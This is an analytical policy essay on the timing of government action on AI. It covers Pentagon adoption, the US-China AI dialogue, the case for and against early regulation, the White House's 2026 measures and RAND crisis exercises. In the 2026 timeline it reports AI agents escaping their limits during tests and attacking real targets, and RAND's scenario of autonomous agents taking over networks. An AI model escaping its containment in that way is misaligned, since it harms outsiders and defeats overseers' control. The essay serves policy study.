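The 180-day limit is a rough measure of how entrenched Claude had become, since the Pentagon allowed up to six months to remove a product it considered a danger to its own systems. But six months is short by the standards of military equipment, and the Pentagon could do without Anthropic because other developers were willing to take its place. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of Hegseth's deadline.

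The department can thus still change its supplier, but it would find it much harder to give up this kind of software altogether, which is the option that matters to a government considering strict limits on AI in targeting. "Any lawful use" also removes a limit that came from outside the chain of command. A future administration can still ban fully autonomous weapons, but it will have to go against the habits of commanders who have fought a war with the system.

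### Agreement with China

In April 2026, two former Biden administration officials discussed Mythos Preview on the podcast *China Talk*, and neither expected much from international rules. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, considered whether norms might work once AI became better at helping people make biological weapons and said, "I kind of doubt it, to be honest." Michael Sulmeyer, who had overseen cyber policy at the Pentagon, asked whether governments had "already missed that moment in AI". Both wanted the United States to keep or extend its lead.

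Wright quotes the two men and criticises them for not even mentioning a treaty. An AI hacking system that escaped control or reached a terrorist group could badly damage both the United States and China, so each has a selfish reason to cooperate. Wright also warns that a longer American lead could make China more likely to strike first, perhaps by attacking Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. The first option would then conflict with this one, since Washington uses chip controls to lengthen its lead.

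Whether it is too late depends on what the agreement would cover. States would probably never have agreed to a general norm against AI hacking, because they have used hacking to spy on one another for decades and are unlikely to give up a much better tool for it. Norms also do little to stop a small group that wants to make a pathogen, so Buchanan's doubt is reasonable. Neither point applies to an agreement between states to warn each other about accidents. States have also agreed to limits late before, as with the 1963 treaty on nuclear tests, which came 18 years after the first nuclear explosion.

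Five months after that podcast, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, alongside the channel for AI incidents. The two governments' published texts nearly match. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as promising the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government as promising it "in November 2026". The agreement set no limits. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, described "no specific new AI developments", and that Trump intended to leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is".

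Washington and Moscow set up their nuclear hotline only after the Cuban crisis, but Washington and Beijing have agreed on the AI channel before any comparable crisis. The channel may help if a cyberattack by a runaway system looks like an act of war, but it does not limit what either side builds. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw little sign of AI arms control in June and called for a new détente based on it. The autumn's agreements did not go that far. The opportunity for limits will narrow as each side's armed forces come to depend on AI, and it could close suddenly if one government believes it is about to gain a decisive lead.

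### Options that widened in 2026

Several developments in 2026 went against the premise that governments' scope to act only shrinks. In March the White House asked Congress not to create any new federal body to regulate AI. In May Trump postponed an order for voluntary reviews of new models, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. On 2 June he signed a weaker version that asked some companies to submit powerful models 30 days before release. By autumn his officials had delayed or blocked releases by the two leading American developers, and companies had signed a White House accord containing voluntary commitments.

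Public opinion made some of this possible. Ferguson cites a poll in which 76 per cent of Americans said that AI needed regulation, and nearly 80 per cent of Trump voters wanted more regulation. State legislators had introduced around 370 AI measures by June, nearly a third of them in Republican-led chambers. In 2025, local opponents blocked or delayed at least 48 data-centre projects worth $156 billion. As Ferguson remarks, Americans were reacting before they had really felt AI's effects, whereas Collingridge's dilemma assumes that the effects come first.

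Congress moved more slowly. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which the law firm Latham & Watkins says would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of American chips through the cloud. Members of both houses later proposed broader laws on frontier AI, but none had passed by early December. The November chip rule covered some of this cloud use without a new law, by controlling the chips that go into the data centres.

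Leicht goes further, arguing that a determined government could tighten its control over AI for years. Frontier development needs huge data centres, a lot of capital and official goodwill, all of which a state can influence. A government could then use the best models to monitor chips and slow down anyone who tried to catch up. Leicht finds this prospect alarming because it would concentrate power in intelligence agencies, but the argument is a serious objection to the second premise. Training a frontier model takes far more equipment than running encryption, which states failed to control in the 1990s because anyone with a computer could run it.

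The argument is strongest for companies on American soil. It is weaker for Chinese developers, who do not need Washington's goodwill and increasingly have their own chips, and it fails for model weights already published. Government options widened in 2026 mostly because officials became willing to take, and voters to support, measures that had seemed out of reach a year earlier. Most of the narrowing was physical. For example, Washington can now withhold a smaller share of chips and has less time before others match a dangerous model.

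A measure is useful only if it is both politically feasible and effective. Mandatory tests on American models became more politically feasible during 2026, and they will remain effective as long as the models they cover are more advanced than those they don't cover.

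## The case for deciding early and the case for waiting

By the end of 2026 Washington had more political support for controlling AI than it had in March, but some of its controls, such as those on chips, were becoming less effective. That could be a reason to use the controls quickly, or to wait until officials know better what to target. Kissinger's dilemma is an argument for moving quickly, but people who accept it still disagree about whether governments should hurry to adopt AI or to limit it.

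### Kissinger's argument in the debate on AI

Writers on AI often cite Kissinger, but hardly any seem to have explicitly applied his statement about knowledge and scope for action to AI. Ferguson did much to revive the statement as Kissinger's biographer, but in his June 2026 paper on AI he drew instead on Kissinger's early work on nuclear strategy and his late support for arms control.

Kissinger and Allison published *The Path to AI Arms Control* in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2023, about six weeks before Kissinger died. In it, they asked whether AI might break governments' monopoly on the means of mass violence or erode nuclear deterrence. They accepted that nobody could know how AI would develop, but thought leaders already understood enough to start making hard choices and should expect to revise them as they learned more. They wanted Presidents Biden and Xi to discuss the dangers privately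 and set up a joint group of scientists and other advisers.

This is his old argument for acting on a conjecture, but instead of asking leaders to be bold, as he had in 1957, he and Allison asked in 2023 for steps that governments could correct, which is closer to Collingridge's advice. Allison gave a Cold War example in his 2024 paper for the Aspen Institute. The United States developed permissive action links, electronic locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code, and it was in America's interest for Soviet weapons to have similar locks. A method for keeping control of a powerful AI model might be worth sharing with a rival for the same reason.

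Most of Kissinger's other late writing on AI concerned a different problem. *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution* argues that the new technology creates a gap between human knowledge and human understanding. A general might get a correct answer from a machine without being able to tell why it is correct. Unlike in the dilemma, where knowledge comes too late, the general has the answer in time but cannot check it, and waiting may not help.

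*The Age of AI*, which Kissinger wrote with Schmidt and Huttenlocher, gave more conventional advice. According to Gardels, it urged the leading powers to compare their military doctrines and to protect nuclear warning systems from cyberattack. It also called for using diplomacy and "the threat of force" to keep the most destructive uses of AI from spreading.

Other writers have made much the same argument as Kissinger without citing him. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns that by the time people properly understand AI systems, it may be too late to intervene effectively, so it recommends early measures that governments can scale up. In *The AI power paradox* (2023), Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, an AI entrepreneur, wrote that governments that do not catch up soon may never do so. Both works are closer to Collingridge than to Kissinger,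 since their main concern is that AI, whoever builds it, will develop faster than governments can regulate it.

### The case for adopting AI early

Richard Danzig, secretary of the Navy under President Clinton, argues for fast adoption. In a July 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he notes that AI automates both the repair of software and attacks on it. Experts disagree about whether attackers or defenders will gain more in the long run, but Danzig thinks that whoever gets a new model first has a "significant but perishable" advantage either way. The first user can repair its own systems before anyone attacks them. It can also hide ways into an opponent's systems and use them as a deterrent.

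The advantage is short-lived because competitors soon produce similar models. Suppose a rival will match a new American model in seven months. An agency that needs two months to start using the model has five months to find and repair its own weaknesses. If it needs nine months, it has no head start, and its opponents could already have been attacking it for two months.

Danzig blames some of the delay on people who see little point in using today's models because they expect a future superintelligence to change everything. He met a similar attitude in the 1990s, when he wanted the armed forces to vaccinate some troops against anthrax. Some members of the Joint Staff preferred to wait for a single vaccine against all biological threats, an idea the biologist Joshua Lederberg dismissed as a fantasy. Kissinger's cautious officials were waiting for more facts, but these staff members were waiting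 for a better tool, so more evidence about anthrax would not have hurried them.

The interviewer Teddy Collins, who had helped write the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, had more often seen officials think too small. They would agree that AI was very important, then offer to make one existing process 30 per cent faster within 18 months. Danzig saw this as part of the same problem. To address it, he proposed more experts in senior posts, closer ties with AI companies and civilian leaders willing to force change on the services.

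The Pentagon's leaders adopted much of this urgency six months later. On 12 January 2026 Pete Hegseth announced an "AI acceleration strategy" to create an "AI-first warfighting force". Ferguson lists its projects, which include agents that help commanders with everything from planning a campaign to striking a target, and a competition to find new ways of fighting with AI. Another project, GenAI.mil, gives three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models. New models are supposed to reach users within 30 days of public release. The strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what its users intend.

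By May Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, was calling the introduction of AI agents on GenAI.mil a "tremendous success". Defense One's *Pentagon leaders love agentic AI. But it's giving cyber criminals nation-state-like powers* (2026) describes staff finishing weeks of work in hours. The article also reports that attackers had the same tools, and warns that moving faster would not be enough to protect the department.

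RAND argues that if early users of AI suffer serious failures, countries that adopt it later and manage the risks well could gain more over time. This is plausible for logistics or office work, where the benefits build up over years. The argument applies poorly to Danzig's main example, because a careful late adopter gains little if attackers have already broken into its systems.

Danzig's argument is therefore strongest for defending software. An engineer can usually reverse a bad repair, so an agency can start with a model it only partly understands. The argument is much weaker for choosing targets in a war, where nobody can reverse a mistake. The advice to hide ways into an opponent's systems is also risky because, as Danzig himself points out, a government hit by an AI cyberattack might not know whether it was deliberate, an accident or the equivalent of a laboratory leak. Such a misunderstanding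 becomes more likely as both sides plant more tools.

The war with Iran also showed the limits of speed. In Ferguson's account, AI helped the United States hit many targets quickly, which depleted its stocks of some weapons just as quickly. But AI did not give American forces a way to reopen the Strait of Hormuz without unacceptable losses. He thinks press reports exaggerated AI's part in the campaign but still frightened America's adversaries.

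### Would a faster race be safer?

Another argument for speed comes from *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), which presents conflicting views of the years before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of valuable tasks at least as well as people. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period of uncertainty, because each state may misjudge what its rival has and intends. She thinks a faster and more open race would shorten that period and give both sides a clearer picture. In terms of Kissinger's dilemma, she wants to speed up the technology so that states know more sooner.

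Miles Brundage replies that speed is the problem, because companies under pressure already cut corners on safety and this becomes more dangerous as models improve. He expected AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027, and to make cyberwarfare and biological weapons much easier.

Kreps's proposal depends on openness, and a race gives each side more reason to hide its progress. Reaching AGI sooner would also show governments only what the technology can do, not what a rival intends to do with it, and in 1936 it was the rival's intentions that were hard to judge.

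### The case for restraining AI early

Ferguson wants governments to limit AI quickly. He argues that China should want to talk now because it is behind, and therefore has to fear an American attack on its weaker computer systems. The Soviet Union, by contrast, was not ready to discuss arms limits until it had roughly caught up with the United States. Ferguson compares the months when only American companies had models like Mythos to the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949.

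He thinks this period is also dangerous. The longer China waits, the more it risks such an attack, so it may act first. It could try to take control of the island's chip factories without invading, for instance by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and daring Washington to resist. An American policy of extending the lead would make acting first more tempting. Anthropic had called in May for a lead of 12 to 24 months, with about 11 times the computing power available to China's AI sector.

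He proposes that AI companies make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. He also proposes that the United States and China use their joint dominance to keep models at the level of Mythos from spreading, much as the nuclear powers did with the bomb in the 1960s.

The history of MIRV casts doubt on the idea that being behind makes a country eager for limits. In 1970 the Soviet Union was behind, and it rejected a test ban that would have kept it behind. China has a strong interest in limits on American models but much less in a freeze that preserves the American lead. Washington would have to give something up in an offer, and Ferguson's comparison with 1945 does not show that Trump would make one. The dialogue that the two presidents agreed to in September contained no limits on either side.

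Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, raise more general objections to copying nuclear treaties. Companies control AI, and when the paper was written, governments had not seriously assessed what an enemy could do with it. Earlier agreements rested on some shared understanding of what each side needed for its security and what inspectors could check. Zelikow and his colleagues also think poorly of the record of universal agreements, including the one on biological weapons.

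Despite these objections, they wanted governments to begin testing at once for the worst things an adversary might do with advanced AI, even though the methods were immature. They argued against waiting for better tests because "knowledge will improve with practice". They also wanted a set of emergency options ready in case AI began to speed up its own development.

In Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that because civilian and military AI are often the same, inspectors would have to look deep into each country's military and commercial secrets, which neither country would allow. They suggest the smaller goal of making military AI easy to tell apart from civilian AI, through separate hardware or verifiable marks. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would enforce these standards, and the companies would join to keep access to valuable markets. Their plan requires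 governments to act before armies finish building commercial models into their systems. In the United States, it may already be too late for some uses.

### Deterring a rival's AI project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that states restrain one another by threat. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state that seemed about to gain overwhelming power through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on the training of a model, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the position of the great powers.

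They want governments to make this deterrence more stable. States would say in advance what kinds of projects they could not tolerate, build data centres far from cities and let one another see enough of their work to avoid panic. If this worked, no government would race for dominance, because each would expect to lose what it had built.

Kissinger's dilemma is especially severe for this proposal. Sabotage has to come before the rival's system is finished, because afterwards the rival may be strong enough to prevent it. But before then, the attacker is unlikely to know enough about the project to justify an attack. Nuclear deterrence was easier in this respect because a government could see a launch and then retaliate, whereas a government considering sabotage must act on a forecast.

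Karl Mueller points out in the RAND collection that leaders will act on what they believe, even if they are wrong. In the same collection, James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to enable a disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power. If he is right, a government that attacked data centres to prevent such a strike would risk war over a mistaken belief.

Mueller suggests safer ways to discourage attack. A state can protect and conceal its facilities, threaten retaliation, or reassure its rivals by sharing technology or information. Concealment and reassurance can work against each other, since hiding a data centre makes it hard to attack but also alarms rivals. Threats of retaliation are weak against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish. Reassurance is the easiest to begin early and to reverse, so it best suits a government unsure how close its rival is.

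### Waiting because change is slow

The best case against hurrying is that governments are not running out of time. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make it in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work inside them. Similarly, after a better AI model is built, companies have to turn it into useful products, and then people and institutions have to change how they work. Adoption is even slower where errors are dangerous, because users demand reliability and the law often requires it.

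If this is right, Kissinger's second premise is much weaker for AI than it looks. Governments would see harms appear gradually and could respond to them, so they would lose little by waiting. In the two-period model, the late measure would avert nearly as much harm as the early one, so the threshold for acting at once would be very high.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to drastic measures on the merits. To stop dangerous models from spreading, a government would have to concentrate AI in a few companies and watch everyone else. A failure at one of those companies could then do enormous damage. They prefer resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm from AI whoever causes it. For example, a hospital that has repaired its software and practised working without it is safer against any attacker, including one who uses no AI. They also want governments to reduce uncertainty by funding research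 and collecting incident reports.

They explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. That is a large gap for a national security official, because the reasons they give for slow adoption have had little effect in the armed forces. The Pentagon wants new models in use within a month of release, and Maven was suggesting targets in Iran before anyone had established how well such systems perform in a major war. Attackers do not have to wait for institutions to change either, so a criminal group can start using a new model the day it appears.

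Their argument holds up better in civilian life, where schools, courts and hospitals do change slowly. It also supports more early action than it seems to, because resilience takes years to build. If a government waited for harm before it started repairing hospital software, it would have neither limits on AI nor protection against the harm.

### Rules that miss, favour large companies or never go away

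In *Radical Optionality*, the legal researchers Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock (2026) give a different reason for caution, which is that governments are bad at predicting technology. They cite a 1992 American law on home taping. Congress wrote it for digital recorders, and personal computers made most of it obsolete almost at once. Winter and Bullock think the hands-off approach to the early internet has aged better. An early AI rule might also become obsolete if it relied on a measurement such as the computing power used to train a model, and developers soon found another way to make models more capable.

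*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) replies that early rules need not aim at a particular harm. A government can require companies to test their models, keep records and report failures without knowing what the tests will find. These requirements produce some of the knowledge people are waiting for. The paper also warns that powerful industries have used the demand for more evidence as a delaying tactic. It quotes a man who helped British American Tobacco delay action on smoking and acknowledged that scientific proof had never been "the proper basis" for political action.

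The reply is convincing for rules about information but much less so for bans. It also leaves open how long a government should keep collecting information before it acts.

Critics also fear that early rules favour companies that are already large. If a law cost every developer $5 million a year, a company with annual revenue of $10 billion would lose 0.05 per cent of it, while one with $10 million would lose half. Some suspicion is therefore natural when a leading company asks for regulation, as OpenAI does in *a blueprint for a federal framework*. OpenAI wants Congress to build a national system on laws that California, New York and Illinois have already passed, which would also spare the company from following many different state laws.

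But leading figures in the industry have not acted as if they expect to profit from rules. According to Ferguson, the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz support Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes such rules. It raised more than $125 million in a year. A legislature can also deal with much of the problem by exempting small developers. This works less well if a small developer releases a dangerous open-weight model, because the law was meant to prevent such a release.

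The fund argues that AI rules would help China overtake the United States, and Trump said much the same in May. A rule that stopped American companies from training better models for a year could erase most of the country's lead. A 30-day review would erase far less of it, and hiring an auditor may cause no delay. The argument is also more an objection to rules at any date than a case for waiting, because if rules help China now, they will probably help it in 2030 too, however much officials have learned by then.

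Winter and Bullock's strongest point is that regulation is hard to change once a government has committed to it. A mistaken rule can also do great harm, and in a separate passage they use nuclear power as an example of overregulation. Heavy regulation made reactors expensive, so power companies burned more fossil fuel instead, and the pollution has probably shortened hundreds of thousands of lives. The law review article discussed earlier counted nuclear power as a success of risk management. Both judgements can be right, since regulators may have made reactors very safe and still caused harm by making them too expensive.

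Some early rules are short-lived, such as the US government's worldwide licensing system for AI chips, which lasted only about four months. Acts of Congress and treaties are much harder to undo. An unsure legislature can give a law an expiry date, although companies that have adjusted to the law may lobby to keep it. Leaving AI unregulated can also become hard to reverse, because firms and armies build their plans around the freedom they have.

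### Waiting to regulate, but preparing now

Winter and Bullock propose "radical optionality", which means avoiding heavy regulation for now while spending almost without limit on the ability to regulate later. Governments would hire experts, set up secure testing, and obtain flexible legal powers and better information from companies. These preparations take years, so a government that starts only when the dangers are unmistakable will probably be too late to respond proportionately. It may then panic and regulate badly, which would hurt the industry too.

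This is the third option in the worked example, a modest early payment that keeps a later measure effective, and most of the arguments for waiting do not apply to it. A government can build a good testing institute without knowing which danger is coming. Doing so places almost no burden on small companies and barely slows American developers.

The United States has not seriously tried it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is the federal government's main AI testing body. Ferguson puts its budget at $10 million, less than a leading company may pay one senior researcher.

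Winter and Bullock's proposal also has weaknesses. They argue that a 5 per cent chance of helping with so important a transition would justify almost any measure. Nearly every project could pass that test, so it does not help a government choose between projects that need the same experts. Their plan also assumes that there is enough time to carry it out. If forecasters who expect AI to replace the best human researchers in 2027 are right, an institution that takes four years to build will open too late. Even an excellent regulator could not recall an open-weight model published while the regulator was still being set up. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may at some point stop being enough, but it is hard to say how a government would recognise that point.

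### What moved the White House in 2026

At the start of 2026, the Trump administration's position was close to the case for waiting, but by the end of the year it was asking companies to hire outside auditors. This shift offers rough evidence of what leads a government to change its position.

| Date in 2026 | What the White House did | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| **20 March** | Asked Congress to create no new AI regulator and to override state laws on developing AI | States were considering many AI laws of their own |
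| **21 May** | Postponed an order on voluntary reviews of new models | Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview six weeks earlier |
| **2 June** | Signed a weaker version | Officials had cut the draft back |
| **29 September** | Signed a voluntary accord with AI companies | AI agents had escaped their limits during tests and attacked real targets |
| **October** | Set up a task force and told companies to report incidents | The accord was in place |
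| **3 December** | Set deadlines for safety teams, outside auditors and other controls | The task force had been at work for about seven weeks |

According to Ferguson, the March document left AI to existing agencies and industry-written standards. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) records that it was a proposal to Congress, which had not enacted it by July.

The White House probably took up reviews because of new knowledge. Mythos Preview appeared 18 days after the March framework and gave officials much better evidence of what a model could do to computer networks. In the following weeks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that someone might use AI and biological data to make something ten times worse than Covid.

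It does not explain why the order became weaker. Politico attributed the postponement to opposition from David Sacks, who had been Trump's chief adviser on AI. Trump said he was worried about the American lead, and he gave no evidence that the models were less dangerous than officials had feared. The evidence from Mythos put the subject on the agenda, but how much the government would ask for seems to have depended on politics.

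The June order did not add much to what outsiders knew either. In September ARI (2026), an advocacy group, published a coalition letter urging Trump to release the still-confidential framework for the voluntary reviews. Officials may have learned a good deal from early access to new models. But outsiders could not judge whether the tests were sensible, and a cautious government would want to find that out before making reviews compulsory.

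On 4 October Trump announced that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead a "Super Intelligence Force" on AI (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force had adopted its charter by the middle of the month (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It told companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, it told them to report rogue behaviour by their models.

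On 3 December the task force met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they also set January dates for control standards and reviews by their boards.

Events are the more likely cause of this second shift. During the summer it became clear that AI agents could escape from tests and harm outsiders, and the instruction to report rogue behaviour was a direct response to that kind of incident. Voters may also have mattered, since most wanted regulation and congressional elections were due in November. We cannot separate these causes by dates alone, and officials also learn about the technology from such incidents.

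The measures themselves are better evidence, because nobody needed the discoveries of 2026 to think of safety teams, auditors or incident reports. Ferguson traces private safety certification in America to the 1890s, when Underwriters Laboratories began testing products, and insurers and building codes adopted its standards. In March the White House already knew enough to ask companies for all three measures, so for these it had reached t_K months before it acted. Kissinger complained in the 1960s that officials ignore a danger until an actual case forces them to deal with it, and the administration's record in 2026 mostly fits that description.

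Delaying these measures seems to have done little harm, because a company can hire an auditor in December as easily as in March. The delay would have been more harmful if one of the escaped agents had done serious damage in between.

It is less clear that the December measures will work. Ferguson quotes the political scientist Andy Hall, who thinks effective self-regulation needs independent experts, broad participation, real consequences for staying out, and regulators, insurers or courts to back up the judgements. The six companies include most of the leading American developers, so participation is fairly broad. But they will choose and presumably pay their own auditors, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". Officials held back several models in 2026 without clear legal power to do so, and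 fear of a repeat may be the strongest reason for a company to keep its promises.

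## Preparing to decide: exercises, trigger rules and disclosure laws

In 2026 the White House asked AI companies to report rogue behaviour and hire auditors, but only after AI agents had attacked real targets. To decide before damage occurs, a government can rehearse the decision, promise to act if particular evidence appears, and pass laws that bring it information while it still has options.

### Rehearsing an AI crisis

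RAND holds two-hour exercises in which ten to 16 players act as the Principals Committee, where the most senior American security officials agree on their advice to the president. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players hear about a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, discuss their options and make a recommendation. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and they must decide again.

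RAND calls this method "The Day After" and first used it for subjects such as nuclear proliferation. According to its *Strategic Information Warfare*, RAND ran six versions of an information-warfare crisis between the United States and Iran in 1995, set at the turn of the century. Girven, a member of the RAND team, counted 52 runs of the AI games in about a year, using nine scenarios such as Cyber Surprise. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds.

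The Robot Insurgency scenario opens with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched it. A week later in the game, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own were responsible. The agents have spread through networks worldwide and begun to take over factories, and their goals are unknown.

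*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of this scenario. The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China, and if they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. Washington could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. When the players did not know whether more attacks were coming, they leaned towards more aggressive measures.

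They also looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications, isolating data centres that might be infected and preparing to disable dangerous robots. But they thought the government had no good way to shut down selected machines and no plan for doing so. All four groups wanted a private channel to Beijing about rogue AI in place before any crisis. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for AI incidents about a year later.

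The Two Moonshots scenario begins with intelligence that China will spend $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence within 12 months. An American company then says it has already achieved it and asks Washington for help. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on the scenario's six runs. Players who mainly feared falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's. Players who mainly feared the technology were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Players who expected whoever came first to gain a lasting advantage also favoured bypassing the government's normal procedures.

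These players split over China because they interpreted the same briefing differently, as Kissinger would have expected. Better intelligence on the Chinese programme might have narrowed the disagreement, but the players would still have had to judge how much risk from AI to accept in return for a lead over China.

In a later scenario, Viral Uplift, an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to make similar weapons. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, report on ten runs of the scenario with 119 participants. Players gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning, which would also help against a natural pandemic.

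### What a game can show

An exercise can reveal that a plan is missing, that two departments expect each other to act, or that nobody knows whom to call. Fixing such faults in advance can sometimes remove the dilemma. Suppose officials can identify an attacker by day 8 (t_K in the earlier notation), and a shutdown has to be complete by day 15 to work. If they need ten days to organise it, they have to start by day 5 (t_S), before they know enough. A rehearsed plan that takes four days moves t_S to day 11, after they have identified the attacker.

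Games are poor evidence of how likely a crisis is. RAND wrote the rogue AI into its script, so the players' alarm doesn't show whether such an attack will happen. The players also emphasized finding the culprit partly because the scenario withheld the culprit's identity.

Real leaders might choose quite differently. Current and former officials filled only 17 of the 50 places in the Robot Insurgency runs, and analysts filled the other 33. In one run, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts. The players had two hours and risked nothing by being wrong. They all played on the American side, so no opponent responded to their moves.

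Smith and colleagues leave judgements about the best policies to later analysis of many more runs. They may also repeat Robot Insurgency with players who can quickly identify the attacker. If those groups decided better or faster than earlier ones, the comparison would be more informative than any single run, though it would still depend on RAND's assumptions about the threat.

Other game designers have the same difficulty. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing exercise about the future of AI. It concludes that races are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial for avoiding catastrophe. This may be true, but a game's rules contain its designers' assumptions about AI, and repeated play does not test them.

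Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, warned policymakers about using fictional scenarios, including war games and worst-case plans, to predict the effects of AI. Girven says that RAND's aim is preparedness rather than prediction, which mostly answers their objection. A minister who treats an exercise's scenario, such as a robot attack on Los Angeles, as a forecast has misunderstood the exercise.

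### Planning for the worst

Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, want national security officials to plan for the most difficult forms an AI crisis could take. They point out that events overturned the plans of three recent presidents. George W. Bush meant to reduce American commitments abroad until the attacks of September 2001. Barack Obama was trying to leave the Middle East when the Arab revolutions drew him back. Joe Biden wanted "stable and predictable" relations with Moscow before Russia invaded Ukraine. Officials could have foreseen many of the forces behind these events but had mostly failed to plan for the worst that could result.

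Chorev and Predd chose their examples from crises that did happen. An official looking ahead also sees many possible crises that will never happen, and cannot prepare fully for them all. Their advice still makes sense for planning, because a plan for a rogue AI takes some staff time and nobody has to carry it out. But it would be dangerous as a rule for action. The Bush administration, for example, assumed the worst about Iraq's weapons in 2003 and invaded.

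### One policy in several possible worlds

Planning for a single worst case can also leave a government unready for other outcomes. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, and Feldman (2026) propose that American officials test each policy against eight possible futures. These combine two possible answers to each of three questions: whether AI will advance to superintelligence or level off for a long period, whether a breakthrough will be easy or hard for others to copy, and whether China is racing to build the most advanced systems.

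Spending on frontier research shows how much the right policy can differ among them:

| World | Superintelligence | Copying a breakthrough | China | Policy on frontier research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One** | Achievable | Hard | Racing | Consider an emergency national programme |
| **Two** | Achievable | Hard | Not racing | Spend enough to get there, but leave time for safety |
| **Three** | Achievable | Easy | Racing | Keep spending high and match each advance with new defences |
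| **Four** | Achievable | Easy | Not racing | Holding back is more attractive, but still risky |
| **Five** | Not achievable for now | Hard | Racing | Invest steadily over the long term |

Suppose an official puts the chance of superintelligence at 60 per cent, the chance that copying will be hard at 30 per cent, and the chance that China is racing at 70 per cent. If the answers are independent, the probability of World One, the future that the emergency programme would suit, is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 13 per cent. An official can therefore be fairly sure that superintelligence is coming and that China is racing, and still have a weak case for the programme.

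The answers partly depend on each other. Sullivan and Feldman expect whether China races to depend partly on how fast Beijing thinks AI is advancing and how hard it expects catching up to be. They also think that if the United States reached superintelligence first, China would probably start racing overnight. An American emergency programme might provoke the same reaction sooner, turning World Two into World One.

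Their treatment of chip exports is more useful for deciding when to act. In World One, they would tighten controls as far as officials could enforce them. In World Three, the value of controls depends on why copying is easy. Controls are essentially useless if China has good chips of its own, but they can still gain time if China relies on stolen models or imitation. Officials can measure how many good chips China makes, so they could decide now what to do if production reached a certain level.

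### How a trigger rule works

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional model that the players' own government had backed, to carry out cyberattacks. In the second half, another developer published an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer helped much. Because the players had no agreed threshold for calling the attacks a national crisis, they spent time debating what they were facing rather than responding to it.

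A trigger rule is a commitment to take a specified measure if specified evidence appears. Officials therefore decide how much evidence is enough before acting on it becomes inconvenient. Normally, an official who wants to act has to persuade everyone else, and waiting requires no explanation. Under a trigger rule, the measure starts by default, and whoever wants to stop it has to give reasons.

A trigger rule for AI hacking could use the British AI Security Institute's simulated network attack, which Claude Mythos Preview completed in three of ten attempts. If a model completed the attack at least once in ten attempts, its developer would have to keep it off general sale for 90 days and let hospitals, banks and other essential services use it to find flaws in their software. Had Washington adopted this rule at the start of 2026, Mythos Preview would have triggered it that spring.

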